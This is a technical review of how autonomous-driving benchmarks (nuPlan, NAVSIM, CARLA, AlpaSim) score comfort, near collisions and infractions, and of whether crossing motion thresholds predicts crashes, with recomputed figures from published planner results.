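For six of the eight planners, the original comfort score was within 2.5 points of the percentage of time the car stood still. Scoring comfort by distance instead raised Orion from seventh place to first, and dropped VAD from first to fifth and SimLingo from third to last.

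Aghajanzadeh and colleagues designed the new score to ignore standing still, so they acknowledge that the fall to 0.06 does not prove it measures comfort well. As a separate check, they compared the score with the planners' speed relative to surrounding traffic, assuming that faster driving is usually less comfortable. The new score falls as relative speed rises, with a correlation of −0.69, while the original score shows no clear relationship.

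Some of that correlation may come from the scoring method. If two cars brake too hard for half a second at the same junction, the one travelling at 10 m/s exceeds the limit over five metres of road and the one travelling at 4 m/s over two. UniAD ranked second but completed only 11% of its routes successfully, so its score may reflect mostly the easier stretches before it failed.

Planners with higher Driving Scores tended to get lower scores on the original comfort measure, with a correlation of −0.73 across the eight planners. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper about a planner called CLAP-AD, found the same correlation across twenty published methods. Among those methods, TCP-ctrl had the highest comfort score, 51.5, but a Driving Score of only 30.5. When *Comfortably Stuck* scored comfort by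 distance and accounted for differences in speed, it found no clear relationship between comfort and Driving Score, though a weak one could easily go unnoticed with only eight planners.

### A check that almost every drive passes

NAVSIM uses the same kind of limits but has the opposite problem, because planners almost never fail the comfort check. *When the Score Becomes the Target* tested 24 planner configurations on about 12,000 scenes each, and the check failed in 410 of 291,504 cases (0.14%), an average of about 17 per configuration. The comfort mark in NAVSIM therefore does little to distinguish one planner from another.

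The low failure rate likely has several causes. The drives last only four seconds, which leaves little time for a violation. The tracker also smooths out much of the planned acceleration. After reinforcement learning, the smaller ReCogDrive model's planned peak acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s² on average, but the simulated car's peak forward acceleration rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s².

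The lateral acceleration check, one of the six, cannot fail because NAVSIM's model of the car always records a lateral acceleration of zero. A car that took a 12-metre-radius bend at 11 m/s would have a yaw rate of 0.92 rad/s, just inside the yaw rate limit. Its real lateral acceleration would be about 10 m/s², which is twice the lateral acceleration limit and more than most cars' tyres can hold.

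Drives that pass can still differ considerably. In a set of difficult scenes, drives by two planners and a human driver reached, on average, only about a third of the limit they came closest to. A planner at that level could double its peak jerk or braking without lowering its score.

In Plan-R1's nuPlan tests with replayed traffic, the highest longitudinal jerk per drive rose after reinforcement learning from an average of 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³ (18%). The comfort pass rate fell from 99.9% to 99.7%, which could be due to chance. With reactive traffic, peak jerk rose by 0.21 m/s³ and the pass rate fell by 0.9 percentage points. The training reward used the same kind of pass-or-fail comfort term, so driving more smoothly than the limits required earned no extra reward.

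This shows the check can miss a change in driving style, but it doesn't show that Plan-R1 became more dangerous. A jerk of 0.90 m/s³ is less than a quarter of the limit, and most passengers would hardly notice the increase. Over the same training, Plan-R1 left the road less often, and its collision score did not clearly change.

A graded mark can show such differences. In one test, the researchers replaced the pass-or-fail mark with 1 minus the largest fraction of any limit that the drive reached. A drive that reached 30% of one limit and less of the others would score 0.7, and one that reached 95% would score 0.05. On the difficult scenes, this reduced the lead of DiffusionDrive's second version over its first from 2.8 to 1.9 points out of 100, but it did not change the order of the planners. Tomov and colleagues take the simpler approach of reporting the highest and lowest acceleration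 and jerk alongside the pass rate.

NAVSIM's second version has two other comfort checks. One of them, the history check, joins the last stretch of recorded human driving to the simulated drive and applies the limits to the whole, which can expose a jolt where the planner takes over. DiffusionDrive's first version passed this check in 98.4% of scenes and its second version in 89.1%.

The extended check compares the simulated drives from two successive plans over the period that both cover. Using a kind of average over that period, the drives must agree to within 0.7 m/s² in acceleration, 0.5 m/s³ in jerk, 0.1 rad/s in yaw rate and 0.1 rad/s² in yaw acceleration. Many more drives fail this check. The larger ReCogDrive model's pass rate in the original scenes fell from 76.9% to 20.4% after reinforcement learning. However, the check measures how much a planner's successive plans differ, and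 two gentle plans can differ by more than these limits.

### Whether harsh driving is dangerous

The best reason to count hard braking as a dangerous event is that it can reveal a late reaction. Suppose two planners approach a stationary queue at 15 m/s, and both stop 3 metres behind it. Planner A starts to brake 53 metres away and has to decelerate at 2.25 m/s². Planner B starts 25 metres later and has to decelerate at 4.5 m/s². Neither collides, and both pass nuPlan's near-collision check, because even planner B's time to collision never falls below 1.15 seconds. Only the motion limits show that planner B reacted 1.7 seconds later. If the road had been wet or the queue a little closer, planner B might have crashed.

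Hard braking also endangers the car behind, which may be too close to stop in time even with a careful driver.

Motion limits can also partly make up for physics that a simulator leaves out. nuPlan moves the ego vehicle with a simple geometric model whose tyres never slip, so a car that corners too fast stays on its line instead of sliding. The limits are the only part of the score that responds directly to such cornering. However, nuPlan checks braking and cornering separately. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² while cornering at 4.8 m/s² passes, but its tyres have to provide 6.2 m/s² in total, which may be too much on a wet road.

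On the other hand, a car sometimes has to brake hard to avoid a crash. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres in front of a car travelling at 15 m/s. If the car respects nuPlan's limits on braking and jerk without smoothing, it takes a second to reach 4.05 m/s² and hits the pedestrian at about 9 m/s (32 km/h). If it reaches 8 m/s² in 0.2 seconds, it stops after 16 metres. The harder stop is recorded as a dangerous driving event, even though it was the right response.

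Such cases are common on Bench2Drive's deliberately difficult routes, where "the correct response is frequently a hard brake or a sharp avoidance", as Aghajanzadeh and colleagues write in the CLAP-AD paper. They also object that the comfort score counts a slight violation as much as a severe one, so it cannot distinguish firm, controlled braking from erratic driving. They left comfort out of their main comparisons for these reasons, although two versions of their own planner scored relatively well on it.

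Experiments in *CCIL* (Guo, Jing and colleagues, 2023) show how far comfort and safety can diverge. The paper tested versions of its planner on 16,220 recorded scenes of about 25 seconds each, with replayed traffic, and measured discomfort as the share of time steps with an acceleration above 3 m/s².

| Version of CCIL | Time steps above 3 m/s² | Scenes with a collision | Scenes more than 2 m from the human's path |
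|---|---|---|---|
| Complete planner | 4.3% | 3.3% | 0.6% |
| Without the controller that smooths its plans | 89.1% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| With the car's own past positions as an added input | 0.6% | 20.3% | 19.2% |

Removing the smoothing controller made strong acceleration about twenty times as common but increased collisions only slightly. The version with the smoothest ride crashed six times as often as the complete planner. It had learned to continue the car's current motion, which keeps the ride smooth but can cause crashes when the road bends or traffic stops.

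These results show that a comfort measure can change enormously while the number of simulated collisions hardly changes. They don't show that harsh driving is harmless. The simulation moved the car along its planned path, so the car could not skid or surprise the traffic behind it. In a real car, acceleration above 3 m/s² for 89% of the time would be intolerable and perhaps impossible to control.

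CLAP-AD's own results on NAVSIM's second version show the same pattern. In the scenes with shifted starting positions, adding CLAP-AD to an existing planner raised the scores for avoiding at-fault collisions from 79.9 to 90.3 and for time to collision from 76.1 to 87.7. The extended comfort score fell from 66.7 to 51.6, but the history check, which uses the actual motion limits, improved slightly. The plans therefore became less consistent, but the driving was no harsher. The car also made less progress, which probably explains some of the gain in safety.

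nuPlan's own score treats harsh driving as much less serious than a crash. Karnchanachari and colleagues give comfort a weight of 2 out of 16, so breaking a motion limit costs a drive at most an eighth of its marks, while hitting a pedestrian costs all of them. In Sharan and colleagues' count, both are one event, and PDM-Closed broke motion limits more often than it caused collisions. A planner that only drove more smoothly could therefore reduce the count by more than one that avoided every collision.

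Planners can weigh harsh braking directly against collisions. TreeIRL, a planner by Tomov and colleagues, searches through possible sequences of speeding up and braking, and lets the car brake at up to 7 m/s², well beyond the comfort limit. The search gives a penalty of 9.8 points for half a second of braking at that rate and 250 points for hitting another car at a relative speed of 5 m/s, so the planner avoids harsh braking unless it is needed to prevent a crash.

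A benchmark could separate necessary from unnecessary hard braking by checking how hard the car would have had to brake when the danger first became visible. If planner B could see the queue from 100 metres away, 1.2 m/s² would have been enough, so its braking at 4.5 m/s² was a late reaction. Hard braking was necessary for the pedestrian, who appeared only 25 metres ahead, because stopping in that distance takes at least 4.5 m/s² even if the brakes act instantly.

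## Where the thresholds come from and whether crossing them predicts crashes

Benchmark designers can justify a threshold by showing either that human drivers rarely cross it, so a planner that does is driving abnormally, or that drivers who cross it more often have more crashes.

A threshold set at the edge of normal driving can miss dangerous behavior and flag safe behavior. The Nanjing expressway recordings suggest that following too closely is common, so such a threshold would miss most of it. Braking at 8 m/s² for a pedestrian is rare, so the threshold would flag it, even though the braking prevents a crash.

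### Limits taken from human driving

According to nuPlan's documentation, its developers chose the limits on acceleration, turning and jerk by examining "a dataset of expert trajectories". The documentation does not give the percentile they used, which greatly affects how many human drives would fail the check. If 1% of human drives exceeded each of the seven limits, at most 7% would fail. If instead 1% of single readings exceeded one limit, and these readings were scattered at random, 78% of fifteen-second drives would fail.

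The experts were the operators of nuPlan's recording cars. Karnchanachari and colleagues told them to drive naturally and safely, on routes they knew, and left out recordings made at night or in heavy rain. The limits therefore reflect careful driving in good conditions in four cities. The limits also seem generous, since the one for lateral acceleration is 4.89 m/s², while nuPlan labels a scenario "high lateral acceleration" when the car reaches between 1.5 and 3 m/s².

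Karnchanachari and colleagues say that nuPlan's thresholds in general are based on the law and natural human driving, and they call the scoring, which they tuned by hand, "an initial proposal". None of these explanations involves crash data.

### When human drivers fail

If a limit marks the edge of normal driving, human drivers elsewhere should mostly stay within it too. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on DeepPlan, a set of 1,182 nuPlan scenarios converted from drone recordings of four German cities and San Francisco. The streets have many more pedestrians and cyclists than those in nuPlan. Each scenario uses one recorded car as the ego vehicle.

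When they replayed the human drivers' own paths, the drivers scored only about 65 out of 100 under nuPlan's default thresholds. On a standard nuPlan test set, human drivers score 96. Canevaro and colleagues attribute most of the loss to false alarms about safe manoeuvres, such as passing close to others in a shared space or leaving the lane briefly to give way. They therefore relaxed seven thresholds, which raised the human score to about 90:

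| Threshold | nuPlan's default | DeepPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Distance against traffic in one second, for full marks | 2 m | 4 m |
| Distance against traffic in one second, for a score of zero | 6 m | 10 m |
| Distance outside the drivable area | 0.3 m | 3 m |
| Longitudinal jerk | 4.13 m/s³ | 6 m/s³ |
| Braking | 4.05 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Speeding up | 2.40 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| Minimum time to collision (TTC) | 0.95 s (Canevaro and colleagues give 1 s) | 0.5 s |

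Some of these changes are large. With a tolerance of 3 metres, a car 1.9 metres wide can drive entirely on the pavement, a metre from the kerb, without failing the check, which is a serious gap on streets full of pedestrians. A car closing on someone at 5 m/s must brake at 2.6 m/s² to stop in time if it starts braking at the old TTC bound, and at 5 m/s² if it starts at the new one.

It is also uncertain how many of the alarms were false. The researchers removed drives in which the human collided, left the road or made too little progress, and a reviewer looked through the rest. But the 1,182 drives total less than five hours. An average human driver crashes about three times in a million miles, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025). Even drivers who took ten times the usual risk would almost certainly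 get through five hours without a crash. The low score may mean that the thresholds don't suit these streets or that people drive with smaller safety margins there, and only crash records from the same streets could settle the question.

Some of the loss may also come from the recordings. The drone data has 12.5 readings per second, and the conversion interpolates linearly between them to reach 20 per second. This can create small kinks in a smooth path, and calculated jerk is very sensitive to kinks.

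Canevaro and colleagues checked the default thresholds only on the human drives, so the effect of the changes on the ranking of planners is unknown.

### Triggers in real cars

Researchers who study ordinary drivers have long used thresholds too, but mainly to find moments worth watching on video. *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006), the largest early study of this kind, fitted 100 cars around Washington, DC, with five cameras, radar and motion sensors. It recorded 241 drivers over about two million miles and 43,000 hours. The researchers recruited a larger share of young and high-mileage drivers than the population has, to capture as many crashes as possible.

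A program then searched the recordings for triggers. The table converts its main values to metric units and compares them with nuPlan's limits.

| Movement | nuPlan's limit | 100-Car trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Braking, whatever the traffic | 4.05 m/s² | 5.9 m/s² |
| Braking with a TTC of 4 seconds or less | 4.05 m/s² | 4.9 m/s², or 3.9 m/s² if the vehicle ahead is within 30 m |
| Speeding up, whatever the traffic | 2.40 m/s² | 5.9 m/s² |
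| Sideways acceleration | 4.89 m/s² | 6.9 m/s² |
| Swerving | Yaw rate of 54 degrees per second | A turn of at least 4 degrees each way within 3 seconds |
| A vehicle closing in from behind | None | TTC of 2 seconds or less, within 15 m, while that vehicle accelerates or brakes at more than 2.9 m/s² |

On an empty road, a car that brakes at 4.5 m/s² exceeds nuPlan's limit but does not set off a 100-Car trigger. The 100-Car triggers did not include jerk.

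Even with these stricter values, most triggers were false alarms. Reviewers watched more than 110,000 video clips and accepted 10,548 as valid. Of these, 69 were crashes, 761 were near crashes, 8,295 were milder incidents and 1,423 involved no conflict. Fewer than 1 in 130 of the clips watched showed a crash or near crash, partly because Dingus and colleagues chose to accept more false alarms in order to miss few real events. They had hoped to keep false alarms below 30%, but car drivers' braking and steering varied too much to do both.

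Some triggers were much more informative than others. In slides on classifying such recordings, Sudweeks, of the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, gives counts of valid and invalid triggers. Of the 11,612 triggers for hard braking or acceleration, 32% were valid, as were 17% of the 30,907 for a short TTC to the vehicle ahead. The share was only 2.6% of 3,357 for high sideways acceleration and 1.9% of 86,299 for sudden changes of direction.

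A later American programme, the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), collected far more data. In *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*, Hankey, Perez and McClafferty (2016) ran a dozen trigger programs on 5.5 million trips, checked the results by hand, and identified 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near crashes. A braking trigger again gave the highest share of valid events.

None of these studies defined near crashes by numerical thresholds alone. Dingus and colleagues defined a near crash as a conflict that required a rapid evasive manoeuvre, with braking of at least 0.5 g (4.9 m/s²) as a guide for reviewers. They also looked for a purely numerical definition but concluded that this was not yet feasible in most cases. One reason was that their radar lost the vehicle ahead during lane changes and mistook guard rails for obstacles, which isn't a problem in a simulator.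 But they also found that near crashes often produce almost the same speeds, distances and accelerations as low-risk everyday situations, and this applies equally in simulation. Near crashes remain "difficult to define", according to *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* (2024).

### Whether near crashes predict crashes

The 100-Car data had eleven near crashes for every crash, but the ratio varied greatly between types of conflict. The ratios below are calculated from Dingus and colleagues' counts.

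| Conflict with | Near crashes | Crashes | Near crashes per crash | Crashes reported to police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vehicle ahead | 380 | 15 | 25 | 4 |
| A vehicle alongside | 115 | 1 | 115 | 0 |
| A vehicle behind | 70 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| Nobody else (for example, running off the road) | 48 | 24 | 2 | 1 |
| An oncoming vehicle turning across the car's path | 27 | 2 | 14 | 2 |
| An object | 6 | 9 | 0.7 | 1 |
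| Anything else | 115 | 6 | 19 | 0 |
| All | 761 | 69 | 11 | 12 |

Half of all near crashes involved a vehicle ahead, but only 22% of crashes did. A total count of near crashes can therefore fall while the expected number of crashes rises. Suppose a change in driving prevents 100 near crashes with vehicles ahead and adds 20 in which no other road user is involved. The count falls by 80. At the ratios in the table, the change prevents about 4 crashes and causes 10. (Most of the 24 single-vehicle crashes were minor, however. Eighteen were light contacts or tyre strikes.)

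Four of the twelve police-reported crashes involved a vehicle behind. Most of these are the kind of conflict that nuPlan excludes from both its collision count and its near-collision check. Excluding them may be reasonable in log replay, but they account for a considerable share of the harm on real roads.

The ratio also depends on the study. SHRP 2 had fewer than two near crashes per crash, and the 100-Car study had eleven. Drivers are unlikely to have changed that much, so much of the gap must come from how the two projects found and classified events.

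Near crashes also have partly different causes from crashes. In *Applying the Crash Trifecta Approach to SHRP 2 Data*, unsafe driving behaviour was present in 70% of crashes and 52% of near crashes. Unsafe behaviour combined with a moment of inattention contributed to over 25% of crashes but only 5% of near crashes. This makes sense because a near crash is by definition a conflict in which someone reacted in time, and drivers who are looking away are less likely to react in time.

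Olleja (2026), in *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, reached a similar conclusion from simulations. Crashes generated from recordings without crashes differed considerably from real ones. They were less severe and led to misleading estimates of how much a safety system would help. This suggests that near crashes differ from crashes in more than their outcome.

The evidence on hard braking compares drivers with one another. *How AI from Automated Driving Systems Can Contribute…* (Driessen, Siebinga and colleagues, 2024), a paper on assessing human drivers, cites four studies to support the claim that measures based on acceleration can predict which drivers will crash. Some insurers already give discounts on this basis. But a link between hard braking and crashes across drivers doesn't mean each hard stop is dangerous. People who drive mostly in cities have to brake hard more often, and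 may also have more crashes, however well they drive.

### Whether the link holds among planners

Published benchmark results allow a rough test of whether planners with more near collisions also have more collisions. The table shows how many points out of 100 planners lost on three of nuPlan's checks with replayed traffic. The top four rows are the leading entries in the 2023 competition, from Karnchanachari and colleagues' results. The bottom five are planners that Canevaro and colleagues tested on DeepPlan with the relaxed thresholds. Each group is ordered from fewest collisions to most.

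| Planner | At-fault collisions | Time to collision | Difference | Motion limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS Tu | 1.2 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| AutoHorizon | 3.7 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| AID | 6.1 | 11.7 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Pegasus | 7.4 | 12.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 |
| PDM-Closed | 10.75 | 22.25 | 11.5 | 27.8 |
| CaRL | 10.75 | 21.92 | 11.2 | 22.3 |
| PLUTO | 11.0 | 19.1 | 8.1 | 30.1 |
| PlanTF | 14.0 | 21.7 | 7.7 | 21.1 |
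| Diffusion Planner | 21.1 | 25.9 | 4.8 | 38.1 |

Nearly every drive with an at-fault collision should also fail the TTC check, because TTC falls to zero just before an impact. This overlap can make the check appear to predict collisions well, as in the competition, where it ranks the four entries in exactly the same order as collisions do. The difference between the two columns is a rough estimate of the near collisions that did not end in a crash. By this estimate, the planners with more collisions in each group had fewer near collisions without a crash.

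This is only partly because a drive with a collision can't also count as a near miss. Among DeepPlan drives without an at-fault collision, about 13% of PDM-Closed's were near collisions, compared with 6% of Diffusion Planner's, probably because better planners escape some situations in which others crash. A fall in near misses could therefore mean that a planner has become safer or that more of its close calls end in crashes.

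Nine planners are too few to establish a rule, and some of the simulated collisions are artefacts of log replay. With reactive traffic, the pattern was similar in DeepPlan but disappeared in the competition. Still, these results do not support the idea that near misses, counted separately from collisions, indicate how often a planner crashes.

Crossing the motion limits doesn't predict crashes any better. CS Tu had the fewest collisions in the competition but lost the most marks for harsh movement. In DeepPlan, Diffusion Planner did worst on both collisions and harsh movement, but there is no clear relationship between the two among the other four planners.

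### Why planners may differ from people

Among human drivers, late braking is often a sign of inattention, which also causes crashes. Olleja found that drivers look away from the road less often and for shorter periods as TTC gets shorter. A person with a TTC of two seconds is therefore probably watching the car ahead. A planner processes every image whether or not there is danger, but it may misinterpret them. The same TTC can therefore mean a different risk for a planner than for a person.

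A planner that fails to recognise an obstacle may not brake at all, and in most of the front collisions in Hiratsuka and colleagues' early tests, the last plan did not slow the car. Such a planner can show no hard braking or high jerk before it crashes. Self-driving cars also seem to fail in ordinary conditions. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of self-driving car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

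Training a planner on the thresholds can further weaken the link between crossing them and crashing. Human drivers in the 100-Car study didn't know the trigger values, but many planners learn from a reward that contains a benchmark's limits, or use those limits to choose between paths. CaRL, for example, learned by trial and error from a reward that Canevaro and colleagues describe as directly aligned with nuPlan's measures. A planner trained this way can learn to stay just inside a limit without becoming any safer.

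A planner may become more dangerous if it learns to stay within the braking limit when only harder braking would prevent a crash. Driessen and colleagues similarly worry that drivers might hesitate to brake hard in an emergency if their insurer penalises it.

### Measuring safety while crashes are rare

The main argument for indirect measures is that crashes are too rare to measure safety by counting them. At three crashes per million miles, an average driver covers about 330,000 miles between crashes. Liu and colleagues note that measuring the safety of self-driving cars from mileage alone could take billions of miles. Near crashes provide some information much earlier, even if their link to crashes is imperfect.

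This argument is weaker for today's benchmarks than for real roads. PDM-Closed had about twenty at-fault collisions in 4.6 hours of nuPlan driving. Even at a constant 30 mph, that is about one every seven miles. The scenarios are harder than average driving and some of the collisions are artificial, but planners at this level crash often enough that a larger test could compare their collision rates directly. As planners improve, this comparison will require larger tests, and indirect measures will become more useful.

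Simulation can also estimate crash rates directly, without relying on near crashes. Liu and colleagues make dangerous behaviour by other road users more frequent in simulation, then correct for it. If a certain dangerous cut-in happens 1,000 times as often in the simulation as on real roads, each crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash. They estimated that Autoware, an open-source driving system, would crash about once every 330 miles in an urban setting, or 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is.

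Another option is to judge driving in context, as Liu and colleagues do in a separate test that grades situations by difficulty. For cut-ins, they calculated how hard the car must brake to avoid a collision and compared this with human braking in 11,701 recorded cut-ins. A case is high-risk if it requires harder braking than 99% of those drivers used, and infeasible if it requires harder braking than any of them used. The car fails only if it collides, so braking hard doesn't count against it.

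Driessen and colleagues propose using an automated driving system to judge human drivers. When a driver brakes hard, the system processes video of the event and calculates the speed it would have chosen. The driver probably reacted too late if the system would have slowed down much earlier, but the hard stop was probably justified if the system would have braked at about the same time.

They demonstrated this with openpilot and three drives in the CARLA simulator, with one of the researchers at the wheel and a target speed of 50 km/h:

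- In the calm drive, two buses blocked the road ahead, and the driver braked in good time.
- In the aggressive drive, the buses were in the same place, but the driver braked at the last moment.
- In the surprise drive, a bus came out from behind a wall and turned across the driver's path, which forced an emergency stop.

A fixed braking limit would probably have flagged both the aggressive and the surprise drives, but openpilot's output differed between them. In the aggressive drive, openpilot's chosen speed dropped well before the driver slowed down, and the gap between the chosen and actual speeds was the largest of the three drives. In the surprise drive, openpilot reacted at about the same time as the driver.

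Three staged drives can show that the idea is workable, but not that drivers who often disagree with openpilot have more crashes. Driessen and colleagues argue that even an imperfect reference system can identify risky drivers, because its errors matter less over many drives. This is less reassuring for planners, because if the reference system and the planner fail to detect the same kind of obstacle, they will agree every time, and the planner's late braking will look justified. A simulator could reduce this problem by giving the reference system the true positions of every road user the planner could have detected.

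## From event counts to a score or a percentage

Benchmarks usually combine their checks into one score per drive and then average the scores. Papers often also report the percentage fall in events. Both figures depend on how much weight each event gets, and that choice can affect a comparison as much as the driving does.

### Gates, weights and penalties

A gate multiplies the whole score for a drive, so failing it can bring the score to zero. A weighted mark only adds its share to an average. nuPlan's Closed-Loop Score (CLS), as Karnchanachari and colleagues define it, uses both:

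CLS = NC × DAC × DDC × MP × (5 TTC + 5 EP + 4 SL + 2 C) / 16

NC is the mark for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying in the drivable area, and DDC for driving in the right direction. MP is 1 if the car covers at least a fifth of the human driver's distance, and 0 otherwise. The weighted marks are for time to collision (TTC), progress (EP), the speed limit (SL) and comfort (C). Most marks are 0 or 1, but NC and DDC can also be 0.5, and EP and SL can take any value between 0 and 1.

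In the first version of NAVSIM, the PDM Score (PDMS) has only two gates, no at-fault collisions (NC) and drivable area compliance (DAC). It weights time to collision (TTC), progress and comfort at 5, 5 and 2 out of 12, and measures progress against a reference planner instead of the human driver. The second version's score, EPDMS, adds a gate for driving direction and marks for lane keeping and further comfort checks.

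CARLA's Driving Score for a route is *R* × *P*, where *R* is the percentage of the route that the car completes and *P* is a penalty factor. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the current formula for the penalty:

*P* = 1 / (1 + Σ *c*ⱼ*n*ⱼ)

where *n*ⱼ is the number of infractions of type *j* and *c*ⱼ is the coefficient for that type. No single infraction can reduce the score to zero.

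The 2026 AlpaSim contest has the simplest rule. It multiplies the progress mark by a gate for each of three checks: at-fault collisions, road departures and corridor exits.

| Event | nuPlan | NAVSIM, version 1 | CARLA 2.1 | AlpaSim contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Gate (half marks for one object) | Gate (half marks for one object) | Penalty, *c* from 0.6 to 1 | Gate |
| Near collision | Weight 5 of 16 | Weight 5 of 12 | Not counted | Not counted |
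| Road departure | Gate | Gate | That distance earns nothing | Gate |
| Wrong-way driving | Gate (half marks from 2 to 6 m) | Not counted | That distance earns nothing | Not counted |
| Exceeded motion limit | Weight 2 of 16 | Weight 2 of 12 | Not counted | Not counted |

The weights determine how much each event counts relative to the others. In nuPlan, a near collision lowers the score of an otherwise perfect drive by 31 points, and exceeding a motion limit lowers it by 12.5. Hitting a pedestrian therefore counts as much as about three near collisions or eight drives with harsh braking.

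### One drive, four scores

Suppose a car covers 200 metres in fifteen seconds, as the human driver did. On the way, it swings around a parked van at 10 m/s, and its centre is in the oncoming lane for 0.8 seconds, or 8 metres. It then pulls in behind a slower car, lets TTC fall to 0.8 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s². It hits nothing, obeys the speed limit, and stays on the road and within 4 metres of the recorded path.

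nuPlan gives this drive 0, because the car went more than 6 metres against the traffic. NAVSIM would score only four seconds, but if all three events fall within them, it gives 42 out of 100: full marks for progress and none for TTC or comfort. CARLA gives 96, because 8 of the 200 metres don't count. The AlpaSim contest gives full marks.

The table compares this drive with some variations on it.

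| Drive | nuPlan | NAVSIM, version 1 | CARLA 2.1 | AlpaSim contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0 | 42 | 96 | 100 |
| Without entering the oncoming lane | 56 | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the hard braking | 88 | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| No events, but the car stops for good halfway | 84 | 79 | 50 | Reduced |
| No events until the car runs into the one ahead at the very end | 0 | 0 | 59 | 0 |

The scores also differ in how much they penalize stopping. A car that stops in the road halfway through its route loses 16 points in nuPlan and 50 in CARLA. In nuPlan, it scores higher than a car that finishes the route after one near collision, although a car stopped in a traffic lane endangers others.

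### Why CARLA changed its penalty

The penalty formula changed in March 2025, so Driving Scores from different years may not be comparable. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the score was multiplied by a fixed factor for every infraction. Version 2.1 adds up coefficients instead.

| Infraction | Version 2.0: factor each time | Version 2.1: coefficient | Version 2.1: factor after one |
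|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Getting stuck in a scenario for four minutes | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Driving too slowly for the traffic (the most it can cost) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
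| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

A first infraction lowers the score by almost the same amount under both formulas, but later ones lower it less under the new formula. A completed route with five collisions with vehicles scores 7.8 under the old formula and 22.2 under the new one.

CARLA made the change because participants had found they could raise their scores by ending a route early. Suppose a planner hits one vehicle in each fifth of a route. Under the old formula, it scores 14.4 if it stops after two fifths and 7.8 if it finishes. The new formula gives it 16.7 for stopping there and 22.2 for finishing.

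The new formula does not completely remove the incentive to stop early. If a planner drives the first 80% of a route without a mistake and would then hit a pedestrian, it scores 80 if it stops just before the collision and 50 if it hits the pedestrian and finishes the route. A planner that can recognise the situations it handles badly can therefore score higher by stopping before it enters them. In a real car, that might be the right decision if the car stops somewhere safe, but the score does not take into account where it stops.

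### Recomputing the 11%

Sharan and colleagues report that LLM-Assist reduced dangerous driving events by 11% compared with PDM-Closed. They don't say how many scenarios contained such an event, but they give the pass rate for each check. The table shows these as failure rates. The sum in the last row counts a scenario more than once if it fails more than one check.

| Scenarios that fail | Replayed traffic: PDM-Closed | Replayed traffic: LLM-Assist | Change | Reactive traffic: PDM-Closed | Reactive traffic: LLM-Assist | Change |
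|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collision | 1.95% | 1.69% | −13% | 2.09% | 1.82% | −13% |
| Near collision | 6.89% | 6.31% | −8% | 6.71% | 6.38% | −5% |
| Road departure | 0.45% | 0.46% | +2% | 0.63% | 0.36% | −43% |
| Exceeded motion limit | 4.81% | 4.39% | −9% | 5.35% | 5.28% | −1% |
| Wrong-way driving | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0% |
| Sum | 14.15% | 12.90% | −9% | 14.83% | 13.89% | −6% |

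Adding up the counts in these rows doesn't give a fall of 11% for any selection of rows, either in one kind of traffic or in both together. If wrong-way driving is left out, the eight remaining percentage changes average a fall of 11.3%, but nearly half of that comes from three fewer road departures in reactive traffic. There is no evidence that Sharan and colleagues calculated their figure this way.

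The claim could still be correct under the paper's definition, which counts each scenario once however many checks the planner fails. Suppose that in replayed traffic every at-fault collision also fails the TTC check, as nearly all should, and that no other failures overlap. PDM-Closed then has a dangerous event in about 136 of 1,114 scenarios and LLM-Assist in about 125, a fall of 8%. If LLM-Assist both came too close and braked too hard in four scenarios, its total would be 121 and the fall would be 11%. The headline figure can therefore change by three percentage points depending on whether a few failures occur in the same scenarios.

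The gains are small in absolute terms. The collision rate in replayed traffic fell by 0.26 percentage points, or about three scenarios out of 1,114. Near collisions occurred in six or seven fewer scenarios, and violations of motion limits occurred in about five fewer.

The number of scenarios is uncertain. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1,118 for the same test set, and PDM-Closed's failure rates fit neither that total nor 1,114. Each drive either passes or fails the TTC and comfort checks, so the failure counts must be whole numbers. But 6.89% of 1,114 is 76.8 drives, and 4.81% is 53.6. The rates fit 76 and 53 drives out of 1,103. LLM-Assist's rates fit 69 and 48 out of 1,093 or 1,094.

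LLM-Assist's results therefore seem to cover about ten fewer scenarios. This would explain the slight rise in its road departure rate, since five departures are 0.45% of 1,103 scenarios and 0.46% of 1,094. The scenarios may be missing for a harmless reason, such as software errors. But all the improvements in replayed traffic amount to only about fifteen fewer failures, so ten missing scenarios could matter a great deal if they were difficult.

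Sharan and colleagues' other tests show that a planner can have a better score than another despite having more events. LLM-Assist normally queries its language model up to four times per step. When limited to one query per step in reactive traffic, it still had a higher nuPlan score than PDM-Closed (92.16 against 91.79), but its five failure rates added up to more (15.75% against 14.83%). It had fewer near collisions (5.90% against 6.71%) but exceeded motion limits more often (7.18% against 5.35%). Its score was higher because nuPlan gives a near collision two and a half times the weight of an exceeded motion limit, whereas adding up the failure rates weights them equally.

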